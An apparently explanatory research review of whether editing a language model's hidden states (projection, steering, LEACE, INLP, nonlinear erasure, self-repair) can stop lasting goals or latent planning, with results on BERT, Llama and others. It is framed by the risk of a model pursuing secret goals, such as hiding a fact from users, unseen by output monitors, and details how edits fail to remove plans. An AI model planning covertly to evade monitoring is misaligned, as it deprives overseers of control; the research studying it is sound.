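# Whether editing a language model's hidden states can prevent lasting goals or long-range planning

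## Where a model can hold a goal or a plan, and how hidden states are edited

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. To produce each word, it computes long lists of numbers called hidden states. Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside such networks, can read and change these numbers while a model runs. One question for AI safety is whether such changes could keep a model from holding on to a goal over a long stretch of text, or from planning ahead. The question matters because, as Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, a model that plans without writing its plan down could work towards secret goals while the people or programs that monitor its output notice nothing.

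Whether an edit could stop this depends first of all on where a model can keep a goal.

### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model turns each token into a vector. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Llama-3.3-70B, a large open model, has 80. Each layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network (the MLP) processes each token's vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token according to those scores, adds it to the text, and runs the stack again on the new token.

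*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector at each token position the residual stream, another name for the hidden state. Each part of a layer reads from this vector and adds its result to it, so the hidden state after any layer is the sum of the original token vector and everything the layers so far have added. What one layer adds stays available to all later layers unless one of them deletes it. Because the vector has hundreds to tens of thousands of dimensions, different pieces of information can lie along different directions without interfering with each other.

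Attention is the only way information moves between tokens, and it moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. At every layer, the model multiplies each token's hidden state by fixed weights to get a query, a key and a value. It then compares each token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens. The closer the match, the more of the earlier token's value is added to the later token's hidden state.

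### Four places where information lasts

In a standard transformer, the hidden state at one token passes up through the layers but is not carried over to the next token. *State Stream Transformer (SST) V2* (Aviss, 2026), a company preprint, describes the model as building a new hidden state at each position by querying frozen projections of the earlier positions. Aviss's own design also passes each layer's state to the next token through a learned blend, so a model of that kind would have one more place to keep a plan.

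The frozen projections are the keys and values. Software stores them in the key-value cache to avoid recomputing them at every step, and this cache is the closest thing a transformer has to working memory. *On the Multi-Index, Multi-Rate, and Multi-Phase Dynamics of Decoder-Only Language Models* (2026) argues formally that the accumulated keys and values are an exact internal state of the system, meaning that together with the incoming token they determine the next state. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) points out, however, that every key and value follows from a hidden state by fixed arithmetic, so software can discard cache entries and rebuild them on demand. The hidden states in turn follow from the text and the weights. Wiping an unedited model's cache and feeding the same text back in therefore recreates the same cache, along with any plan it contained.

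Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) show in *Latent Introspection* that the cache can carry information that the text does not. They added a vector for a concept, such as death or music, to the middle layers of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it computed the cache for a fixed first exchange of a conversation. Then they stopped adding the vector and asked the model whether anyone had injected a concept. When the prompt included a document explaining how information can travel through the cache, the probability of "yes" rose from 0.8 percent without an injection to 39.9 percent with one. Without the document, it rose only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. Random noise of the same size had almost no effect.

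It is debatable whether this is introspection, because injection also shifted the answers to some confusing factual questions by up to 25.8 points, and Llama-3.3-70B did worse with the explanatory document than without it. That dispute hardly affects the question of memory. The words of the first exchange were identical with and without the injection, so the difference can only have reached the second exchange through the cache. Lindsey's *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a related effect in Anthropic's models. When an experimenter put the out-of-place word "bread" into a model's reply, the model later described it as an accident. When the experimenter also injected a "bread" vector into the activations preceding that reply, the model accepted the word as intended.

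Cached state can also outlast a conversation. *KV-LTM* (2026) describes a long-term memory for personal assistants that keeps each session's cache and later appends new tokens to it.

A third place a model can hold a goal or plan is the text it has already written. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, call a plan explicit when it is part of the model's output and implicit when it exists only in hidden activations. An explicit plan is usually reasoning written before an answer. An agent, meaning a model that takes actions through tools, may also keep notes in files. Whatever the model wrote becomes input at every later step, and editing the hidden states does not change that text.

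A model can also hold a goal in its weights, the numbers learned in training that stay the same in every conversation. A goal in the weights does not have to be present as an active vector at any given moment. It can be a tendency to build the same representation whenever the text triggers it. Removing that representation once then achieves little, because the next forward pass (one run through the stack) can produce it again. Persistent state is goal or plan information that stays available over many tokens, whether in the cache, the text or the weights.

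### What a single edit reaches

If a researcher edits an 80-layer model's hidden state at token 100, just after layer 40, that token's hidden state differs from there through layer 80. Its keys and values in layers 41 to 80 also differ, because the model computes them from the altered hidden state. The model may also pick a different next token.

The edit leaves most of the cached keys and values unchanged. Those of token 100 in layers 1 to 40 were computed from hidden states below the edit, and those of tokens 1 to 99 are untouched in all 80 layers. *Curved Inference* (2025) describes the residual vectors of earlier tokens as frozen under caching, meaning that the model neither recomputes nor updates them. In the upper layers, token 101 can therefore attend to the edited version of token 100 and the original versions of all earlier tokens. If token 60 also carried the plan, token 101 can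 retrieve it from there.

Maar and colleagues edited models in the middle of rhyming couplets, at only one token. In two Gemma models, an edit at the line break worked slightly less well than an edit at the rhyme word just before it. They suspect that some information bypassed the edited line break and went directly from the unedited rhyme word to the second line.

Timing matters for the same reason. If a researcher switches on an edit after the model has read a prompt, the prompt's cache stays unchanged. To change the information later tokens get from that cache, the researcher has to rerun the prompt with the edit on or change the cached entries directly. When the edit stops, its effects on the cache remain, as the concept injections showed.

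Researchers who want to remove a direction thoroughly therefore apply the same edit at every layer and every token position. According to *From Directions to Cones* (2025), this "effectively prevents the model from ever representing this direction". But the information may remain, since the model could also represent the same fact or plan along other directions.

### The basic edits

Any edit to hidden states, as opposed to a change in the prompt or the output, is a representation-level intervention. The simplest kind of removal is projection. Let h be a hidden state and v a direction, written as a vector of length one. The edited state is

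h′ = h − v(v·h)

The dot product v·h measures how much of v the state contains, and the formula subtracts that amount of v. The component along v becomes v·h − (v·v)(v·h) = 0, and everything at right angles to v is unchanged. Concept erasure methods remove as many directions as needed so that no probe in a given class can detect the concept. The experiments on Claude's J-space remove the part of a hidden state that a sparse set of word-promoting directions can express.

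Steering adds a vector instead of taking one away:

h′ = h + αv

Researchers often obtain v by averaging the hidden states over prompts that produce some behaviour and subtracting the average over prompts that do not. The number α sets the strength and sign of the steering. Projection removes only the component along v that the state already has, whereas steering adds the same amount to every state, so a large negative α can push that component past zero and make it negative.

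Jalal-Kamali (2026), in *From Behavior to Mechanism*, used both edits on one behaviour of Llama-3.3-70B. The model sometimes "derailed", mostly by asking for clarification or going off task when the prompt called for a piece of writing. Without steering, it derailed on 40 percent of 50 test prompts. When Jalal-Kamali added the derail direction at layer 40, the rate rose steadily with α, from 0 percent at −12 to 86 percent at +12. The median length of a hidden state at that layer was 12.1, so the strongest edits were about as long as a typical hidden state. To remove the direction, Jalal-Kamali projected it out at all 80 layers, because later layers can otherwise add it back. Derails fell from 21 to 9 of 50 prompts, and from 23 to 5 of 50 when the two halves of the data were swapped.

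A drop like that proves little without a comparison, since any crude edit to a network may disturb its output. The standard check is to repeat the edit with a random direction. In Jalal-Kamali's study, this left 19 and 23 derails, compared with 21 and 23 in the unedited model, although it changed the wording of more than 40 of the 50 completions each time. This is a fair control for steering, because both vectors change the hidden state by the same amount. It is a weaker control for projection. In a space of 8,192 dimensions, a hidden state's component along a random direction is typically only about one ninetieth of the state's length, so projecting it out removes very little. A stricter control would remove a component as large as the one removed in the real edit, but unrelated to the behaviour.

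Ablation also covers cruder removals, in which the researcher replaces a component's whole output with zeros (zero ablation) or with its average over a dataset (mean ablation). Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, consider mean ablation slightly more principled, because an activation of zero has no special meaning in the network. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) notes that mean ablation deletes the information that varies across the dataset and preserves what is constant. This is useful for studying a narrow task but can mislead researchers studying goals. If every prompt in the dataset triggers the same goal, that goal is part of the average and survives the ablation.

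Activation patching overwrites a hidden state with one from another run. Heimersheim and Nanda's example uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The researcher runs the Louvre prompt and saves its activations, then runs the Colosseum prompt and overwrites a chosen activation with the saved one. If the score for "Paris" goes up and the score for "Rome" goes down, that activation carried information about the landmark. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, the test doesn't identify the parts of the model that handle English grammar or complete facts about places.

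Copying an activation from an altered prompt into the original one tests whether it was necessary for the original behaviour, while copying from the original into the altered prompt tests whether it was sufficient to restore that behaviour. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other. For example, if either of two components is enough to produce the answer, corrupting only one changes nothing because the other still works. A researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither mattered.

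### Reading a hidden state

Researchers must find a plan before they can edit it, and they can look for one with a probe. A probe is a small classifier that takes hidden states as input and learns to predict some property, such as the word that will end a line. Most probes are linear. They compute softmax(Wh + b), where h is the hidden state, W and b are the learned weights and biases, and softmax turns the results into probabilities.

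A probe can easily score well for reasons unrelated to what it is meant to detect. Jalal-Kamali's probe had 8,192 inputs and 100 examples, so it could fit the training data perfectly even if they contained no signal. Jalal-Kamali therefore scored it only on held-out examples and repeated the procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels to measure the accuracy expected by chance. The probe reached an accuracy of 0.87, against 0.5 for guessing. A probe of the same design on a far smaller Llama model, which had not produced the responses, still reached 0.72. Much of what the main probe detected may therefore have been a property of the prompts, some of which were more ambiguous than others, rather than a decision by the large model.

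Transcoders give a more detailed reading at a higher price. A transcoder is an auxiliary network that learns to imitate one MLP. Hanna and Ameisen give its two steps:

z = f(W_enc h + b_enc), and MLP output ≈ W_dec z + b_dec

Here h is the MLP's input and f is an activation function. Training pushes most entries of z to zero on any given text, so that each entry, called a feature, ideally fires for a single concept. An "accountant" feature, for example, fires on texts about accountants or raises the score of the word "accountant". A researcher can set a feature to zero or multiply it, then observe how the output changes. Hanna and Ameisen zeroed features and boosted them to five times their usual value, then compared the results with those from making the same edits to randomly chosen features. Zeroing random features occasionally did harm too, but boosting them did not help.

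### Forward and backward planning

A model that outputs one token at a time might still choose a later word in advance. Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for this kind of planning. Forward planning means that a current representation causes a specific word or concept to appear at least two tokens later. Backward planning means that the same representation also shapes the words in between so that the planned word fits.

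Their example of both is the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The natural continuation is "an accountant", and the choice between "a" and "an" depends on a noun that the model has not yet produced. If an internal representation of "accountant" makes the model output "an", the later noun has determined the article before it. Maar and colleagues found the same pattern in question answering across 23 open models. Steering towards a noun that takes a different article changed both the article and the noun.

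"The capital of Texas is Austin" satisfies only the first condition. A model may represent Austin as early as the word "Texas", and removing that representation may stop the model from producing "Austin" two tokens later. But the model would produce "is" after "Texas" even without that representation, so Hanna and Ameisen do not count this as backward planning.

Both definitions suit plans to write a particular word, and nearly all the clean evidence is about such plans. A lasting goal, such as winning a game or hiding a fact from the user, may never correspond to any single word. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that researchers would then have to find a direction in the hidden states that represents a broader act, such as a refusal or a suggestion, before tracing what causes that act.

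A hidden state can contain information about a future word even when the model is not planning for it. Hanna and Ameisen mention a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict many of its future tokens, but the task requires no planning. Information in a hidden state can also go unused. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, describe how this could happen in a poem. If the line break attends strongly to the rhyme word, information about the rhyme will collect there whether or not any later computation uses it. They therefore distinguish two terms. A planning-compatible representation is one from which a probe can decode the future word markedly better than from other positions. A causally active planning site, or planning site for short, is a position and layer where replacing the hidden state changes the model's later output. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, Ma and Rui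 found that a probe could decode the coming rhyme at the line break, but patching the hidden state there had almost no effect. Editing that position would have removed the decodable information about the rhyme while barely changing the couplet.

### Three meanings of "prevent"

The claim that an edit "stops" a plan can mean different things. For example, a model might have read a line ending in "fright" and be about to end the next line with "night".

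An edit may replace the plan's content, so that the model writes a line that ends in "rain". To show this, patching or steering must reliably produce the new word where the unedited model produces the old one. If the claim is about backward planning, the words before it must also change to fit. Such a result is good evidence that the edited state was a planning site, but it isn't evidence against planning, because the model still carried out a plan.

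An edit may instead impair planning, so that the model rhymes less often or writes "a accountant". Evidence for this requires performance to fall across many tasks that need planning and hold up on tasks of similar difficulty that do not. Without that comparison, general damage to the model could explain the fall. Edits of the same size in random directions are also needed as controls.

Even a clear impairment doesn't show whether a plan existed, because the edit may have stopped the model from reading a plan that is still stored in the cache. One can test for this by copying the hidden states suspected of holding the plan into an unedited run. If that run produces "night", the plan had formed.

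To stop a plan from forming, an edit has to ensure that no representation anywhere comes to determine the later output. One failed probe or one patching experiment that finds nothing is not enough to show this. New probes trained on the edited hidden states would have to fail to detect a plan, patching would have to find no planning site at any layer or position, and behaviour that depends on a plan would have to disappear. The researcher would also have to observe the model long enough to see whether the plan returns from the earlier cache, from the written text, or from the weights at the next opportunity.

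Redundancy makes it harder to remove a plan by editing. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) proves, for a simplified single-block model, that the effects of patching a component and of ablating it in the weights do not bound each other. If several components each carry enough of the plan, patching any one of them can flip the output, but deleting any one of them doesn't change it. Later layers may also compensate for what an edit removed. Patching results hold only for the kinds of prompt tested, as Heimersheim and Nanda warn, so a model that never forms a plan when writing couplets might still form one when writing computer code.

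## Erasing part-of-speech information from BERT

To delete a goal from a model's hidden states, a researcher first has to find it. If the researcher trains a probe and then removes the direction the probe relies on, the edit removes only what that one probe found. The same information may remain in the vector in another form, which the probe could not use but the model can.

Researchers have studied this problem most closely with grammar in BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT's attention runs in both directions, so each token draws on the whole sentence, and it was trained to fill in masked words. The base version has 12 layers and hidden states with 768 dimensions. BERT is not thought to have goals, but linguists have labelled the part of speech of every word in large collections of text, so researchers can check what an edit removed. Labels of that quality are much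 harder to get for goals.

### Erase the property, then test the model

A probe can show that a hidden state contains information about grammar, but not that the model uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) therefore erased grammatical properties from BERT's hidden states and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. If accuracy falls more than it does after a comparable random edit, the model was probably using the property.

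Their erasure method was iterative nullspace projection (INLP):

1. Collect the hidden states of many words, each labelled with the property. Elazar and colleagues used 100,000 words.
2. Train a linear classifier to predict the label from the state. Its weights form a matrix W with one row per class.
3. Remove from every state its components along the rows of W. Now Wh′ = 0 for every edited state h′, so this classifier gives all words the same scores.
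4. Train a new classifier on the edited states, remove its directions too, and repeat until a new classifier does hardly better than always guessing the most common class. Elazar and colleagues stopped within one percentage point of that baseline.

One round of removal is rarely enough. Suppose hidden states had two dimensions, the average noun lay at (1, 1) and the average verb at (−1, −1), and the second dimension had four times the noise variance of the first. The best linear classifier would rely mostly on the first dimension, with weights proportional to (4, 1). Removing the component along (4, 1) moves the average noun to about (−0.18, 0.71) and the average verb to about (0.18, −0.71). The averages still differ, so the next classifier can also distinguish nouns from verbs.

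Elazar and colleagues first edited the states after BERT's last layer. With nothing masked, BERT only has to reproduce a word in its input, and it did so 94.1 percent of the time. A linear probe identified which of 12 parts of speech a word had with 92.3 percent accuracy, compared with 31.8 percent for guessing the most common one. INLP removed 264 directions over 22 rounds. Word prediction fell to 61.9 percent, whereas removing 264 random directions lowered it only to 89.7 percent. When the researchers then supplied the correct part of speech as an extra input and retrained the output layer, accuracy rose to 97.3 percent, about what the unedited model reaches with the same extra input. The loss of part-of-speech information is therefore enough to explain the drop.

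On the harder test, predicting masked words, accuracy fell from 57.0 to 33.3 percent, compared with 54.6 percent after the random edit. It fell most on small grammatical words, from 78.0 to 4.3 percent for conjunctions and from 82.3 to 16.6 percent for determiners, while for nouns it fell only from 42.9 to 34.3 percent. After the edit, BERT predicted "rotate" where the text had "and". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the edit and 3,982 times after it. The model now often chose the wrong kind of word, as one would expect if the edit had removed part-of-speech information.

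Other properties were easy to decode, but BERT apparently didn't use them to predict words. A probe could detect the start of a phrase with 85.1 percent accuracy, compared with a baseline of 59.3 percent, yet erasing this information barely changed word-prediction accuracy, which went from 94.0 to 94.2 percent. The rhyme information that Ma and Rui could decode at line breaks was also apparently unused.

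None of this answers the objection. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that INLP removes only the linearly readable information that their classifiers could identify. Those classifiers may also have picked up features that only correlate with part of speech.

### A guarantee for all linear probes

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, replaced the search for directions with a theorem. Let X be a hidden state and Z its class label. A linear probe computes Wx + b, and the simplest possible rival ignores x and always gives the same answer. The theorem is that no linear probe can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant answer if and only if all classes have the same mean hidden state:

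E[X | Z = i] = E[X] for every class i.

This holds for every convex loss, which includes the cross-entropy loss normally used to train probes.

If all the class means coincide, a linear probe cannot achieve a lower convex loss than a constant output. This is because the probe's average loss over a class is at least its loss at the class mean, and its output is the same at every class mean. Conversely, suppose a constant output minimises the cross-entropy loss. Then the gradient with respect to the probe's weights must be zero when those weights are zero. For class i this gradient is p_i(E[X] − E[X | Z = i]), where p_i is the frequency of the class, so it is zero only if the class mean equals the overall mean.

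To erase a concept from linear view, it is therefore enough to make the class means equal. Many edits would do this, including setting every state to zero. Belrose and colleagues derived the one that changes the states least, in mean squared distance:

r(x) = x − M⁺PM(x − E[X])

The matrix M whitens the states, meaning it rescales them to have equal variance in all directions. P projects onto the whitened directions in which the states covary with the labels, and M⁺ undoes the whitening. All these quantities are computed from averages and covariances, so the method needs no training loop.

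With two classes the formula becomes easier to compare with INLP. Let μ be the overall mean, δ the difference between the class means, Σ the covariance matrix of the states and w = Σ⁻¹δ, the weights of the best linear classifier for classes with equal noise. Then

r(x) = x − δ · (w·(x − μ)) / (w·δ).

INLP measures how far a state lies in the direction of a classifier's weights and subtracts that amount in the same direction. LEACE takes a similar measurement but subtracts along the line that joins the class means. In the noun and verb example, the difference between the class means, δ, is (2, 2), and the direction LEACE measures along, w, is proportional to (4, 1). The average noun (1, 1) moves to (1, 1) − (2, 2) · 5/10 = (0, 0). The average verb also moves to (0, 0), so LEACE makes the two averages equal in one step, which INLP could not do in its first round.

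This addresses the objection because, after the edit, every linear probe fails, including those nobody has trained. In practice, researchers estimate the means and covariances from a sample, so a probe may still do slightly better than the baseline on new data.

### Repeating the experiment on BERT

Belrose and colleagues repeated the BERT experiment with 18 part-of-speech tags and unmasked text. They erased the tags at one layer at a time and let the remaining layers run. After 20 rounds of INLP, a linear classifier could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one. By then INLP had reduced the rank of the hidden states by 360 out of 768, while LEACE reduced it by 17.

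The two methods also had their largest effects at different layers. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, but it removed hundreds of dimensions, so that damage can hardly be attributed to part of speech. LEACE changed word prediction only mildly up to layer 8 and had its largest effect at layer 11. Linear probes predicted part of speech best in earlier layers, so choosing the layer with the highest probe score would have meant editing where the edit did little. Elazar and colleagues had also found the largest effect at layer 11 for unmasked text, after subtracting the damage from random edits. With masked words, though, the effect was largest around layer 3 and at layer 12, so the best place to edit also depends on the task. A weak effect in an early layer is hard to interpret, because later layers may rebuild what the edit removed.

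*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) applies the full test to the methods, with random edits as a control. It also tests mean projection, which removes, for each class, the direction from the mean of all other classes to the mean of that class. The unedited model predicted 94.12 percent of unmasked words correctly.

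| Erased property | Method | Directions removed | Accuracy after erasure | Accuracy after as many random removals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency relation (41 classes) | INLP | 779 | 8.74% | 4.67% |
| | Mean projection | 41 | 79.49% | 93.98% |
| | LEACE | 41 | 86.82% | 93.71% |
| Fine part of speech (45 classes) | INLP | 765 | 14.60% | 4.86% |
| | Mean projection | 45 | 65.39% | 93.85% |
| | LEACE | 45 | 70.96% | 94.01% |
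| Coarse part of speech (12 classes) | INLP | 240 | 72.95% | 90.21% |
| | Mean projection | 12 | 86.87% | 94.05% |
| | LEACE | 12 | 90.18% | 93.95% |

In two of the three cases, random projections did more damage than INLP, probably because the states have only 768 dimensions. Removing 779 random directions erases everything, and removing 765 erases almost everything. INLP's directions overlap a good deal, so they remove fewer dimensions. In the masked version of the experiment, 900 of them lowered the rank by only 440. The failed control doesn't show that BERT can do without grammar, because edits this large can't test whether it can.

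Smaller edits give a much lower estimate of how much BERT relies on coarse part of speech. Elazar and colleagues measured a loss of 32 points with INLP. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured losses of 21 points with INLP, 7 with mean projection and 4 with LEACE, though from a single run. The INLP figures are probably too high because they include the effects of damage to other information. The LEACE figure may be too low because LEACE leaves in place any part-of-speech information that is not linearly readable.

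The random control for LEACE is also weak, because removing twelve random directions hardly changes a state. For masked words, the average cosine similarity between original and edited states was 0.99 after random removal and 0.93 after LEACE. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a stricter test, in which the random edits matched LEACE in energy, roughly the size of the change. It erased negation from BERT and measured how much the distance between pairs of nearly identical sentences shrank. The relative shrinkage at layer 11 was 0.099, compared with 0.001 for the matched control, and at layer 3 it was 0.032, compared with −0.002. On this measure, LEACE does more than just disturb the model. However, the measure covers only hidden states, and the paper's separate tests of behaviour passed only 8 of 11 checks that the edit had affected the intended concept.

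### What every linear probe misses

The theorem covers only linear probes. For example, a dataset could have four two-dimensional hidden states, with nouns at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and verbs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have a mean of (0, 0), so the theorem's condition already holds and LEACE changes nothing. A linear probe trained with cross-entropy loss ends up with weights of zero and gives each class a probability of one half. But a nonlinear probe that computes x₁·x₂ can classify all four states correctly, because the product is positive for nouns and negative for verbs.

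(The theorem concerns loss rather than raw accuracy. A line that cuts off one corner of the square classifies three of the four points correctly, but training with a convex loss gives a probe no reason to settle there.)

A transformer's feed-forward layer can easily compute this product. For these four points,

|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂| = 2x₁x₂,

and a feed-forward layer can build each absolute value from two hidden units that pass positive inputs and block negative ones. Four units are therefore enough. If the layer writes the result to the hidden state along some new direction, a linear probe at the next layer can read the label perfectly, although no linear probe could do so one layer earlier.

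Even the output step, which scores each word linearly, can use the hidden information. If the model has a vocabulary of four words and each word's weights equal one of the four points, the state (1, 1) scores 2 for its own word, 0 for two others and −2 for the last. The model always picks the right word, and therefore the right part of speech. No single linear score separates nouns from verbs here, but picking the highest of four scores does. Belrose and colleagues note that, more generally, a second classifier can recover the erased concept from the output probabilities of a first.

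Belrose and colleagues state that if no probe in a class can beat a constant answer, the model cannot use the concept either, provided that the class is expressive enough relative to the model. Linear probes are not expressive enough relative to several layers of BERT. In defence of linear erasure, they point to evidence that networks tend to encode features in linear subspaces, so the four-point case might be rare in practice. Studies of nonlinear erasure provide evidence on whether it is.

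### Erasure against nonlinear probes

Erasure can be extended to equalise more than the classes' means. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) first applies LEACE and then removes the two directions in which the classes' covariances differ most. This would remove the class information in the four-point example, where x₁ and x₂ have covariance +1 among the nouns and −1 among the verbs, but it would also remove everything else, because the state has only two dimensions.

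Even both steps together can miss information about a concept. For example, if the eight points (±1, ±1, ±1) are labeled by the sign of x₁·x₂·x₃, both classes have the same mean and covariances, so neither step removes anything, but the product still gives the label. Avitan and colleagues therefore add a search with a nonlinear probe. They train a small neural network to predict the concept, move each state in a direction that reduces the prediction, and train a new network every eight rounds, because a new probe can find information that the previous one missed. This search repeats INLP's loop with a stronger probe, but it lacks LEACE's guarantee.

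Other methods try to make the full distributions of the classes match. LEOPARD, from *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025), looks for a projection that makes the classes indistinguishable by a kernel-based distance. With the kernel it uses, this distance is zero only if the distributions are identical. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, repeatedly adjust an encoder to reduce a kernel-based measure of dependence on the unwanted concept while retaining dependence on a task the user cares about.

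Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train an autoencoder, in which one network compresses a hidden state into a code and a second rebuilds the state from the code and the concept label. Training penalises any dependence between the code and the concept. Because the second network receives the label, the code can omit the concept, but it must contain nearly everything else in the state. Simai and colleagues prove that a code which permits perfect reconstruction and is fully independent of the concept hides it from every possible probe. The proof assumes that the concept is independent of everything else in the state, and ordinary training may not achieve perfect reconstruction or make the code fully independent of the concept.

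Most of these groups tested their methods on Bias in Bios, a collection of short biographies, each labeled with a gender and one of 28 professions. They tried to erase gender from BERT's representation of a biography while keeping the profession readable. Always guessing the more common gender is right about 53.5 percent of the time.

| Method | Gender accuracy of a nonlinear probe | Profession accuracy | Measured by |
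|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| FaRM (2022) | 58.8% | 55.6% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| KRaM (2023) | 56.4% | 51.4% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | 54.1% | 54.1% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | 55.9% | 65.5% | Saillenfest and Lemberger |
| Obliviator, without profession labels | about 56% | about 56% | Simai and colleagues |
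| Obliviator, with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% | Simai and colleagues |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56% | about 74% | Simai and colleagues |

Nonlinear erasure has improved quickly, and the newest method loses much less information about profession than earlier ones. The nonlinear methods lowered the accuracy of predicting profession by between about 6 and 29 points. All of them still keep a good part of that information, since always guessing the most common profession is right only about 30 percent of the time. On the same kind of data, LEACE made linear probes fail on gender and lowered profession accuracy only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent.

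The two groups' figures are not strictly comparable. Saillenfest and Lemberger probed with standard networks from the scikit-learn library. Simai and colleagues used a larger network with five hidden layers and kept the best of three attempts, which makes their test of leakage stricter. But they also reported the best of five training runs of the eraser, which makes it look more effective than it typically is. Erasure was also less complete in their results for larger models. On states from a Llama model, a probe still identified gender in about 63 percent of cases, while profession accuracy was about 81 percent.

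Simai and colleagues also report additional probes and a statistical test for any remaining dependence on the concept. Using several kinds of probe helps because they fail in different ways. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier can detect small clusters that a smooth decision boundary would cut through. If any probe succeeds, the erasure has failed. If they all stay close to the baseline, a simple leftover signal is unlikely, but no number of failed probes proves that the information is gone. Belrose and colleagues cite earlier studies in which erasure fitted with one kernel did not protect against probes with another.

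They also conjecture that no practical edit can stop every nonlinear function from recovering a concept without badly damaging the rest of the state, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, a state could hold the information in encrypted form, though ordinary training is unlikely to produce this. A more realistic concern is that the model's later layers may well extract information from hidden states better than a probe can. Those layers were trained together with the layers that produce the states over the whole of training, while a probe gets only a labelled dataset and a short training run.

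### Erasing while the model runs

Most tests of nonlinear erasure pass the edited vector to a separate classifier and never return it to the model. For Obliviator this is partly a technical limit because, as Avitan and colleagues point out, its output can have a different number of dimensions from the original state.

Simai and colleagues did try putting their vectors back into a model, replacing the last-layer states of Qwen2.5-7B as it generated text, with toxicity as the concept. The model's perplexity, a measure of how improbable its text is, rose from 3.44 to 2,807, and it no longer produced usable text. Passing states through the autoencoder without changing the concept did similar damage, so the cause was imperfect reconstruction. A larger code brought perplexity down to 10.9 and toxicity from 0.163 to 0.050. For their main generation results, they used a gentler edit that keeps the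 original state and adds only the difference between its toxic and non-toxic reconstructions. This works better, but it steers the model without removing the original information from the state.

The researchers edited the last layer because attention to unedited tokens in later layers partly undoes edits to earlier ones. They also found that some edits hide a concept without removing it. After one steering method that matches the classes' means and covariances, new probes detected toxicity in 71.3 percent of states, compared with 86.8 percent of unedited states. When the researchers inverted the edit before probing, detection rose to 84.9 percent.

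Linear erasure is easier to run inside a model, and the strongest reply to the objection relies on this. Belrose and colleagues applied LEACE to the input of every layer, which they call concept scrubbing. They fitted the edits from the first layer to the last because an edit at one layer changes the states at all later ones. If a feed-forward layer turns a nonlinear trace of part of speech into a linear direction, as in the four-point example, the edit at the next layer removes that direction. INLP can't be used this way because its damage accumulates over layers until the output is gibberish.

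Scrubbing severely impaired larger language models. It raised LLaMA-30B's average loss from 0.62 to 1.96 bits per byte of text, while erasing random directions at every layer left the loss at 0.62. Pythia-12B's loss rose from 0.62 to 3.20. A program that ignores context and predicts words by their overall frequency scores 2.66 on the same data. Since that program also uses no information about the sentence's grammar, the scrubbed Pythia model must have lost more than part of speech. By the standard set out earlier, these results are strong evidence that scrubbing impairs word prediction, but weak evidence that it does so only by removing grammar. Belrose and colleagues call for tests on narrower concepts.

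After scrubbing, each layer can still use nonlinear traces within its own computation. But LEACE removes the part-of-speech information that any linear probe could find, not only what one probe found, so the objection now holds only if the model uses the remaining information nonlinearly. Researchers can test this with nonlinear probes and by observing the model's behaviour.

LEACE's guarantee also covers only the concept as labelled. The method needs examples with and without the concept, and it gives the two groups the same mean hidden state for that kind of text. To erase a goal, researchers would need reliably labelled cases in which the model has the goal and cases in which it does not. If the labels track something else, such as the topic of the conversation, the guarantee applies to the topic rather than the goal.

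Some concepts are also impossible to remove alone. In Simai and colleagues' toxicity data, the topic of a prompt predicted toxicity with 71.4 percent accuracy, so an edit that keeps the topic leaves toxicity at least that predictable. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measure this entanglement by erasing one concept with LEACE and recording what fraction of another concept's readability disappears with it. When they separated the concepts before erasing one, accuracy on the group of examples with the lowest accuracy rose by an average of 21.89 points for a similar amount of leakage. Separating concepts can't help when one implies the other. If a line of verse ends in "fright", any later layer that attends to that word has enough information for a decent guess that the next line will end in "night". To remove every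 trace of the plan to write "night", an edit would have to remove "fright" as well.

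## How later layers make up for a removed component

Later layers can rebuild a concept that an edit erased. When a researcher removes a component, such as an attention layer, later layers can also change their outputs and restore much of the lost effect. Researchers call this self-repair. It can cause an edit to fail at stopping a plan. It can also mislead researchers, because a component may have been carrying the plan even if removing it hardly changes the output.

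### Direct and total effects

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied self-repair in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model from Google DeepMind. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as the sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they measured how much each layer contributed to the score, or logit, of the word the model rated most likely.

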